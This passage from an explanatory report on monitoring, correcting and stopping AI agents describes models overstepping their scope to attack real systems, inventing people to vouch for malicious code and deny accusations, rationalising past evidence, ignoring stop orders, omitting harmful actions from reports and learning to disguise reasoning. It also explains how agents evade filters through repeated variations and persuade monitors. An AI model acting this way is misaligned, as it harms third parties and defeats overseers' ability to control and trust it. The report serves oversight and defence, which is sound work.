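*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that the two kinds of reading complement each other. Access to an agent's reasoning improved detection when the agent revealed something in it that its tool calls didn't show. The paper still uses monitors that don't see the reasoning as its standard, because the reasoning may be missing or unfaithful.

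Giving everything to one monitor is not equivalent to using separate monitors. Anthropic's monitor had the reasoning, actions and tool outputs, and it passed 99% of what Mythos 5 did. OpenAI's live monitor for Astra also receives everything. An operator should check whether a monitor of this kind has the same weakness.

The price of the second reader is more false alarms. If the readers' false-alarm rates are a and b, the combined rate is

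a + b − (the share of good actions that both flag).

If two readers each wrongly flag 2% of good actions, together they wrongly flag between 2%, if they flag exactly the same ones, and 4%, if they never flag the same one. For the agent in the earlier example, which takes 10,000 actions, that is about 200 to 400 false alarms, or about 350 with the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured.

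When the two readers make the same errors, this drawback is smaller, but the second reader also catches less of what the first one misses. The two readers can still be copies of the same model, as in Howe and Carroll's experiment, as long as they work in separate sessions.

The reader that doesn't see the agent's reasoning has to examine every action the monitor covers, even those approved by the reader that does. Howe and Carroll considered a system that is cheaper to run, in which a small monitor passes doubtful cases to a larger one. They warn that it fails here, because the small monitor won't pass on a case when the agent's reasoning has persuaded it.

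The harness can use a disagreement between the readers to decide what to check. If only the reader without the reasoning objects, the agent's argument may have persuaded the other reader. The harness should find the premise that argument depends on and test it. For Mythos 5, this would have been the claim that the package registry was a copy. If only the reader with the reasoning objects, the agent may have written down a doubt or an admission that isn't visible in its actions. The harness should hold the next consequential action until someone has read that passage.

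Two readers still don't replace a list of permitted addresses, because they can't supply a fact that neither has received. Before the internal model recognised a real company, neither reader would have had much reason to object to its attacks on neighbouring machines.

### Whether the stated belief drives the action

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic tested this by resampling the run from action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. Anthropic edited the tool outputs to make the environment look more real or more fake, for example by changing certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns.

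At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays when the evidence pointed to a real environment, up from about 11%. Its behaviour hardly changed. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whether the evidence pointed to a real environment, pointed to a fake one or was unedited. At action 58, that rate was between 74% and 89% in all three conditions. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

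This doesn't prove that the stated belief was insincere, because a model that says a target might be real may still think it probably isn't. Anthropic also tried adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. It stopped when told for certain that the target was real but not when it only thought it might be, which is reckless for an action that could harm strangers.

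The model's answers about its effect on real systems were also unstable. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% without new evidence. Even a 1% chance of attacking a public software registry would have justified a quick check.

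The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, in 27% of answers compared with 13% for an ordinary question. It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%). Anthropic says that neither effect is large and that the wording of a question can change the answer. Some of the private note's effect may have come from its different wording. An overseer who wants to know what an agent believes should ask in several ways and treat a reassuring answer as weak evidence.

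The internal model's behaviour depended more on the content of its reasoning. Anthropic went back to the point where the model had recognised a real company and replayed up to ten more actions. The model backed off in 5.5% of replays when Anthropic changed nothing, and in 14% when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a neutral opening. It backed off every time when the opening stated that the situation was real, and never when the opening stated that the internet was simulated.

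That model's answers about what it would do still predicted its actions poorly. Anthropic asked it whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it continued the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do. It accepted the rule against attacking real systems but rarely concluded that the rule applied.

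An agent may also mention a limit and then ignore it. In simulated security exercises, the UK AI Security Institute examined a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to go out of scope. Astra considered the scope of its task in every one, but still often attacked targets outside it. According to the institute's findings in OpenAI's system card, Astra often asked the user for permission but sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. A monitor that searched for the word "scope" would have found it in every run of that subset, even when Astra ignored the limit.

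### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic also used two tools to look for signs of unwritten doubts in Mythos 5's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes and produces text. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a short description in ordinary language. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

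The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated than in comparable text (11.6% of positions versus 8.2%), although the sentences themselves contained no such hedges. There was a similar hint in the autoencoder's descriptions, which indicated that the environment was real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulated one.

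The autoencoder also described some of the model's answers as rationalisations. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) showed a consistent signal of rationalisation. One description was that the model was "building a justification for continuing". The signal also appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which the internal model promised to stop at a real target but carried on. The tool found no reliable signal in answers where that model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

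Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. The autoencoder can produce false statements, and the T-lens gives only a score for each word. The tool that gave the rationalisation signal may also have simply described the text, since in those answers the model was arguing that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued.

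The results agree with the evidence from the unstable answers, but they are more useful as a check on other evidence than as an alarm, because most of the statements about a simulation produced no contrary signal. Other researchers are testing simpler tools. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, trained to detect when a planted hint has determined a model's answer. The paper compares the probe with a monitor that reads the full reasoning.

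### How Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July, a week after it began its review, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In its view, the false briefing had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they met were simulated. It was encouraged that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped after recognising a real company. But it said that how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour.

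Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and its July account relied on statements in the models' reasoning. By September, it attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also criticised its earlier method, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

The additional tests weakened each part of the July explanation. Mythos 5 could recognize the signs of a real system when it saw them without the history, and raising its doubts barely changed what it did. The internal model's decision to stop, which had seemed reassuring, rarely happened again.

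Anthropic still says the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. In September, it also did not find that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. The change matters most for deciding how to fix the problem. An accurate briefing and a closed network would be enough if the models had only made an honest mistake. But if they also discount evidence that would stop them, they may next act on a false premise that comes from somewhere other than the briefing.

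Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its account of itself. Anthropic still places the most trust in the reasoning text and the answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, though both depend on the model's own account. Resampling doesn't depend on that account, but its results can change depending on how researchers edit the run. Because other models graded most of the outputs, Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

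### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

Howe and Carroll cite earlier work by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising reasoning text in training can teach a model to disguise its reasoning without removing the bad behaviour. Such penalties may therefore be an unreliable way to correct biased reasoning.

Suppose the shop penalised its agent during training whenever a grader found a sentence such as "these orders may be real, but I'll delete them anyway". The agent could avoid the penalty by leaving the orders alone, or by deleting them without writing the sentence. If deleting them still completes the task and earns a reward, training favours the second option. The agent is then just as dangerous, but the monitor no longer gets a warning. Rewarding text that looks trustworthy carries a similar risk, because a model can learn to write such text without becoming trustworthy.

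An agent's reasoning can become less informative even when training doesn't grade it. Howe and Carroll rewarded their model for its choices and for using the correct format, not for the content of its reasoning, which still became more biased. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning. Yet Astra's control over that text grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

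Developers can instead change the behaviour that the reasoning serves. Anthropic has been adding exercises that teach limits, and repairing or removing training tasks that rewarded models for breaking the rules. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that make models easier to monitor without encouraging concealment, and *Learning to Be Monitored* is an early attempt to design such methods. Developers have to test these methods with monitors and situations not used in training, because a model may learn only to satisfy the monitor it was trained with.

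### Who can read the reasoning

A developer can store and search everything its models write, but its customers may receive much less. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw reasoning, while OpenAI provides only summaries for its reasoning models and withholds the raw text for safety reasons. Google shows the full reasoning in a console on its Vertex AI service, but software that calls the model receives only a cryptographic signature, which a monitor can't read.

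An operator who receives only summaries of an agent's reasoning can't give a monitor the reasoning itself. A summary may leave out the hesitation that would have alerted the monitor, such as Mythos 5's brief remark that a sign-up page seemed to be on the real internet. Summaries may also be missing. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated security runs. The institute had planned to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber evaluations. An operator should record a missing summary as a gap in the evidence, so that nobody mistakes it for a run in which the monitor found nothing wrong.

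Even the raw text can be hard to follow. The institute found that Astra's writing is more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models and more often includes unclear phrases. The institute could still generally understand the reasoning, but it has preliminary evidence that the text becomes less readable later in a long task, when a false premise may already have shaped many actions.

Outside evaluators depend on the access a developer gives them. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning on two of those days. It couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on how often each model wrote that it suspected a test.

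Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Claude incidents. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. A report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026 concerns the speed of AI development and is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic redacted much of that report. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

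Anthropic publicly released one of the incident transcripts, the Mythos 5 run, including the model's reasoning, so that other researchers could analyse it. Anyone building a monitor can test the monitor on that transcript with and without the reasoning. In July, Anthropic said it couldn't yet release the other transcripts because it had to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

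## Halting the agent, correcting it and leaving things safe

When a monitor or a premise check finds a mistake, the overseer has to decide how forcefully to respond. The table lists seven interventions, from the mildest, telling the agent the fact it is missing, to the strongest, taking away its access.

| Intervention | What it does | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a fact | Adds missing information to what the model reads | The action depends on that fact, and a further mistake would do little harm |
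| Remind the agent of its scope | Repeats what it may act on | The reminder comes just before the action, and a block stands behind it |
| Question the agent | Makes it state its grounds | Never by itself, but it helps to find the false premise |
| Block one action | Refuses a single tool call | The action was an isolated slip, and the agent has a permitted way forward |
| Pause | Starts nothing new but keeps the run | Someone can check the premise soon, and nothing already running does harm |
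| End the run | Closes the run and everything it started | The false premise has shaped many steps |
| Withdraw credentials | Makes other systems refuse the agent | Nobody can reach the run, or the agent holds access it should not have |

Facts, reminders and questions only add text to what the model reads, so whether they work depends on how the model responds. The other four work even if the agent doesn't comply, because the harness or an outside system enforces them.

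If an agent is halfway through an irreversible action, the overseer should pause it first and work out the correction afterwards, rather than start with a weaker intervention such as questioning it. An agent that is deleting files, for example, may delete many more while the overseer questions it.

### Facts and reminders

A fact changes an agent's action only if the action depends on that fact. When Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's discovery of the real company, adding proof to the transcript that the company was real had little effect, but adding notices that forbade access had a large effect. The table shows how each addition affected reading and more serious actions.

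| Addition | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Record of an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Banner saying access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The banner reduced the more serious actions by nine-tenths but reading by only a little over half, so it would not have protected private records well. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. With that many replays, the operator's note could have shown zero even if the true rate were as high as about 6%.

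The note may have worked better than the banner because it was more forceful, or because it came in a user message instead of a website's output. An operator can test which matters for its own agent with the method in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026). The experiment delivers the same order to halt either in a command's output or as a message in the conversation. It counts the commands the agent runs afterwards and separately records whether the agent mentions the order, since an agent can acknowledge an order without obeying it.

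Even when told unambiguously that its host was real, Mythos 5 still looked for a simulated way to publish its package in 22% of replays. The statement corrected its belief about one host, but it still had the same task and no permitted way to finish it. Whoever corrects an agent should therefore also tell it what it may do next, even if that is only to stop.

Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points close to its harmful actions to test the effect of a scope reminder, a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it read, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two and 40% after three. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

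Three turns is a very small part of a run of almost 1,900 actions. A clear statement of scope in the original prompt may still work better, because these replays began when the model was already on a harmful course. For an agent already on such a course, the harness should deliver the reminder when it holds a consequential action. It must also be able to block the action, since the reminder failed one time in ten even when it was most recent. The test used a single reminder, so it does not show whether the effect lasts when a harness repeats the reminder before every action.

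### Questions and a permitted exit

Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system, but it always withdrew the claim when Anthropic then asked who had granted permission. In one exchange, the model first put the chance that it was authorised at 95%, reasoning that taking part in the exercise was itself authorisation. When asked who had granted permission, it wrote that it should have stopped when it realised the system was live, and it gave up looking for the flag. By then it had probably deleted a real user's record.

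The question directed the model to ownership or permission, which it raised in only 1.5% of cases in replays without such questions.

The internal research model also conceded readily. Anthropic told it that it had accepted signs of a simulation while explaining away signs of the real internet, and asked whether this was biased. The model admitted at least some bias in every answer and fully admitted it in 60%, but it changed its conclusion to "real" in only 28%. Mythos 5 was harder to correct, and challenging it changed what it did in only 7% of cases.

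The wording may explain part of the difference. Opus 4.7 had to identify a specific grant of permission, and there wasn't one, while Mythos 5 only had to justify carrying on, and it could always produce another argument. An overseer should therefore ask for something a person or program can check, such as who gave permission or which record shows that a folder holds test data, and check the answer before letting the agent continue.

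When Anthropic put similar questions to Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at points in the recorded runs, their answers acknowledged the bias almost every time. But other models had produced those runs, and the newer models may be less likely to acknowledge their own mistakes.

An agent can concede an error more easily if it is allowed to stop. The internal model always took a permitted exit when it was offered one soon after losing its target, but took it less than half the time once it had begun debating whether the internet was real. The harness should therefore offer the exit as soon as an agent meets an obstacle, and repeat the offer whenever it refuses an action.

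The agent's way of aborting a run also has to work. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times. If the harness had counted the attempts, it could have paused the run after the second or third and alerted someone.

### Why a blocked action comes back

Blocking an action does not correct the belief behind it. If the harness stops the shop's agent from deleting the orders, the agent still thinks they are invented and still has to empty the folder. It may instead move the files, overwrite them or delete the whole folder. Agents often make a new plan without correcting the false belief, as the failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study showed.

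Mythos 5 often behaved this way when auto mode blocked it, though its changes to the blocked action were fairly simple. Anthropic expects auto mode would broadly have stopped the model, but ran too few replays to measure how often the model would get through.

Repeated attempts can defeat a good filter. Suppose a filter catches 90% of attempts to delete live data, and its errors are independent. If the agent tries ten variations, the chance that the filter catches them all is

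0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the harness pauses the run after three refusals, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If it pauses after the first refusal, the chance is 10%.

The harness should count all attempts to produce the same effect together, whichever tool the agent uses. Otherwise, three attempts with three different tools would look like three unrelated mistakes.

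A refusal can also correct the agent's mistaken premise. "Permission denied" only prompts the agent to look for another way. A better refusal would explain to the shop's agent that "orders-test" receives live orders, which are outside the agent's scope, and that it can create a new test folder or end the task. The harness should then ask the agent what it now thinks the folder contains and hold any action that still treats the orders as invented.

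### Waiting for the agent to stop itself

A mistaken agent may not notice the problem and stop on its own. The internal model did so in the original run, but in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic gave other models the same transcript from the point where the internal model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays, Mythos 5 in less than 1%, and the rest never did.

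A small chance of stopping can add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping during each stretch of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. But if the model makes the same choice for the same reason each time, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. It has since introduced real-time monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

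### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue's agent was running on her Mac mini in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, when it lost her instruction to wait for approval and began deleting her email. She was messaging it from her phone.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to clear out old mail, one of which included a comment about looping until the mail was all gone. Yue wrote that she had to run to the computer as if she were defusing a bomb.

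IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue's later message telling the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the machine. The agent admitted that it had violated her instruction and promised not to do so again. That promise offered her little protection, because an agent can lose a promise the same way it lost the instruction.

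Yue's posts don't show why her messages didn't stop the agent. The model may have read them and carried on, or the harness may have held them while the agent worked. A chat message can't stop an agent unless the model or the harness acts on it.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed what determines whether an agent takes another turn in 17 agent frameworks, the ready-made software that developers use to build harnesses. In some, the framework's code controls this, for example by enforcing a maximum number of turns. In others, it depends on the model's output. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, for example, continues until Claude replies without requesting a tool or reaches a turn limit, if the developer has set one. An agent that responds to an instruction to stop by requesting another tool therefore gets another turn, unless it has reached that limit.

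A stop control should bypass the model and act directly on the harness. It must also work from whatever device the overseer is likely to have with them, which for Yue was her phone.

### What a stop can leave running

Stopping the agent may not stop an action it has already started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested this by interrupting a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took effect.

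*Stop Means Stop* (2026) found similar faults in current agent frameworks. An action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. When a paused run resumed, it could also repeat an action from before the pause, which could charge a customer twice.

These faults can also give the agent a new false premise. If the harness reports to the shop's agent that the deletion was aborted when it had finished, the agent will plan its next step as if the orders still existed. After a stop, the harness should check what happened and give the agent that result.

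*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists what a stop should guarantee. Once the harness accepts the stop, no new tool call or model request may start. The harness must also withdraw any open requests for approval. Otherwise, an engineer who finds an old request an hour later could approve it and restart the deletion.

The harness can kill a running command along with everything the command started, but this loses partial work and may leave a change half-finished. It can instead let a harmless background job continue, as long as it notifies the model that the job is still running. The shop's deletion is harmful, so the harness should kill it and have someone assess the damage.

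What a stop prevents also depends on where it takes effect. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a model provider can stop its model from answering requests, but the program around the model keeps running, and tool calls already issued can still go ahead. Completed changes also remain. To stop the shop's deletion, somebody would have to end the job on the shop's own server or make the database reject it.

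Pausing an agent preserves its history, which is useful if only one premise is wrong. But if the false premise has influenced hundreds of steps, the history is full of conclusions that depend on it, and the overseer should end the run and start a new one with facts that someone has verified. The agent's own summary is a poor starting point because it may include the false premise as fact.

### Sub-agents, queued jobs and credentials

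An agent may have delegated work to other agents before the overseer stops it. *Quine* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can start child agents that run in the background and inherit its history. If the shop's agent delegated part of the clean-up, each child would start with the claim that the orders are samples. Correcting the parent would not correct the children, so the harness would have to stop them all or check and correct each one.

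*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that stopping an agent can set off new work. For example, another program may act when an agent's regular signal stops. The paper proposes a separate shutdown controller that uses records of everything the agents have started. The agents must not be able to change the records or the controls.

At the shop, the controller could work in this order:

1. Refuse new actions and new sub-agents.
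2. Disable any task that would start when the agent goes silent.
3. Hand any service that must continue, such as taking payments, to a trusted replacement.
4. Cancel running and queued jobs, and turn off schedules.
5. Revoke the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents, then end them.
6. Remove saved instructions and settings that could restart the work.

The shop should immediately kill any deletion that is already running, without waiting for the fourth step. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping everything.

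Agents may also pass work to one another through a channel nobody intended for this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the software-sharing company Hugging Face. According to *The Law of Stop*, the agents communicated through a shared store of software components they were supposed only to read. Closing such a channel is another way to interrupt a group of agents, although each agent may continue with what it has already received.

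One organisation can stop all of these agents only if it controls them all. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation loses this ability when its agents work with agents that belong to others. If the shop's agent has sent a job to a delivery company's agent, the shop can block the delivery company's agent from the shop's systems, but it has to ask the company to cancel the job.

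Withdrawing credentials is useful when an overseer can't reach the run. Yue, for example, might have been able to revoke the agent's access to her mail account from her phone. But an agent that is still running may find other credentials to use. The PocketOS agent encountered a credential mismatch and then found a more powerful credential in an unrelated file. The overseer should stop the run at the same time if possible, and revoke any other credentials the agent could have found.

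Cutting off access can also leave a task half-finished. If the shop's agent has removed orders from one table but has not updated the payments table, losing its credentials leaves the two inconsistent. Cutting off access is still usually better than letting the deletion continue, but someone then has to repair the tables.

### When the safe state depends on a false premise

A stop can do harm if the system chooses its safe state while it still misunderstands what happened, as a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which then dragged her.

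Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise (2024) commissioned to investigate, found that the car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped with her underneath it. After a frontal collision, the car's software would have made an emergency stop and kept the car where it was. But the laser sensors had detected only her raised leg just before the impact, so the software classified the collision as a side impact, for which its response was to pull over to the outermost lane.

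The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and wrote that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

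The car eventually stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving capability and did not recognise that a woman was trapped. Koopman (2024) reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

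The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash, which is not necessarily the condition with the lowest risk. He argues that after the car lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit, it should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again.

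Pulling over was a reasonable default, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews. Cruise had defined five levels of reduced capability, with responses ranging from finishing the day's work to stopping quickly in the lane. But those levels described faults in the car. The collision response also depended on locating the pedestrian correctly, and the car had no way to allow for a mistake about that.

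After a surprise, a system should choose the safe state that relies on the fewest unverified assumptions. For the robotaxi, staying still for a few seconds relied on fewer assumptions than pulling over, which was safe only if nobody was under or in front of the car. The equivalent for the shop's agent is to stop changing data and leave everything as it is. Even cleanup, such as deleting temporary files or restarting the website, could do further damage if the agent is still wrong about what those systems contain.

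Halting a system also causes problems, so the operator should decide in advance how long each system can stay halted and who will take over. The shop might keep its website open for browsing but stop taking orders for an hour. An agent that runs a heating system can't leave it off in winter, so its safe state might be a fixed temperature that simpler equipment maintains.

### Undoing the damage

Rolling back a mistake also depends on assumptions about the situation. Suppose the harness stops the shop's deletion at 9:20 am, after the agent has deleted 2,000 of 5,000 orders. Customers have placed 140 orders since the last backup at 3:00 am, and the agent has deleted 60 of them.

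Restoring the whole 3:00 am backup over the live database would bring back 1,940 of the deleted orders. It would also erase the 80 newer orders that had survived, so the shop would be missing all 140 orders placed since the backup.

For a safer rollback, staff should first copy the current database so that they can undo any mistake in the repair. They should also pause the next backup if it would overwrite the good backup with damaged data. They can then load the 3:00 am backup into a separate database, find the 1,940 missing orders and copy only those back. They will have to rebuild the remaining 60 from payment records and confirmation emails. Before reopening the checkout, staff should compare the restored orders with the payments, because customers may have cancelled some orders or received refunds since the backup.

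The mistaken agent should not do this work unsupervised. It could list what it changed, but staff should check the list against the database's log, because the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* often left harmful actions out of their reports.

An operator cannot undo some of the changes an agent makes to other people's systems. The internal research model left a remote-control script on the machine it broke into, and the early Opus 4.6 changed the settings of a third party's system to make it easier to access. Ending those runs did not undo either change. Anthropic notified the affected organisations, and it is up to the systems' owners to remove such a script, restore the settings and replace any exposed passwords. If a model logged back in to remove its script, it would be entering the machine without permission a second time.

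## Who watches, and who may order a stop

A stop control only helps if someone is watching and has permission to use it. Suppose the shop's night engineer has to phone three managers in turn before she may interrupt another department's agent, and each takes ten minutes to reach. If the agent deletes 100 orders a minute, the shop loses 3,000 orders while she asks for permission.

Six parties might notice a mistaken agent, and each has some reason to let it carry on.

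| Party | What it can see | How fast it can act | Interest in not stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The task and the agent's messages, but rarely the server logs | Seconds if watching, hours if away | Wants the task finished |
| Team running the agent | Tool calls, logs and the environment | Minutes, if someone is on duty | Has deadlines, and may have caused the error |
| Security or safety team | Traffic and alarms across many systems, but not always the purpose of a task | Minutes, if someone is on duty | Little, though others blame it for needless outages |
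| Senior management | What other people report | Hours or days | Revenue, release dates and reputation |
| Model's developer | Everything on its own systems, and less of what its customers' agents do | Seconds for an automatic block, longer for a decision | Earns money when people use the model |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever its agreement allows, often after the event | Days or weeks | Wants to keep its access, and sometimes its fee |

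The team running the agent usually has the best view of a run, but it has a stake in the result. A security team has less at stake, but it may see data leaving a machine without knowing whether the task requires it. No party in the table combines a full view, a fast response and no stake in the outcome.

An operator can separate the power to stop an agent from the power to restart it. The user, the team and the security staff should each be able to stop a run without asking anyone. If the system has a safe state, a needless stop causes some delay, while a missed one may mean losing a database. Restarting should require a second person who has checked the disputed premise and gains nothing from finishing the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the related recommendation that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its work.

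Under this rule, the night engineer could have paused the deletion at once and left the other department to argue for a restart in the morning. Needless stops still do harm, because a team that faces many of them will look for ways around the control. The operator should record the harm each one caused and why it happened.

### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a security exercise to compare two practice networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

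In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also stopped related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

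AISI therefore took at least two days to notice the activity and less than an hour to stop it. An instant stop would have shortened the incident by about 2% at most, whereas an alert on the first evening would have prevented most of it. Agents can also do a lot in an hour. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days in the attack on Hugging Face, or more than 160 an hour.

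The alert depended partly on luck. It came from general monitoring that did not follow the exercise itself, and was triggered because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on the software-sharing site GitHub. An agent doing similar things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI says that real-time monitoring of the exercise could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. IST found no real-time monitoring in the OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI incidents. IST had rehearsed a loss of control at an AI company in two exercises in 2025, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged behind what models could do.

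A GitHub user also noticed the attack and warned publicly that the code was malware while the agent was still running, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report. The user had no authority over the run, and the warning didn't stop the agent, which denied the accusation and had one of its invented people support the denial.

AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario, and it describes the evidence as mixed. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to think that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. But in other runs, agents behaved the same way even though they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people, since AISI had not thought such an instruction necessary.

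iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that it was probably 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". It still seems to have treated the project's developers as part of the exercise, after coincidental matches in keywords and network names led it to them. If so, the main error concerned scope, as it did with Opus 4.7.

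The overseers were also relying on an outdated assumption. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding finer network controls, real-time monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. By the time of the iTnews article, it had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

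### What people approve and what they catch

Real-time monitoring can raise an alarm sooner, but a person may still approve the wrong action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. This doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to think harder about the direction of the work than about individual steps.

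In Anthropic's comparison of paid testers with auto mode, the testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The share that auto mode blocked did not change with session length.

The testers would have added little to auto mode. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers rejected six that it would have allowed. If either objection had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

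Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, and someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But a quarter of real interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and about half of its command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder, describing another Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. *The Data Is In, and It's Weird* (2026) says the share exceeds 40% among experienced users, who also interrupt at a higher rate, about 9% compared with 5%. It describes this as a new kind of supervision, in which people no longer approve each step but intervene when something looks wrong. The Decoder,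 however, concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

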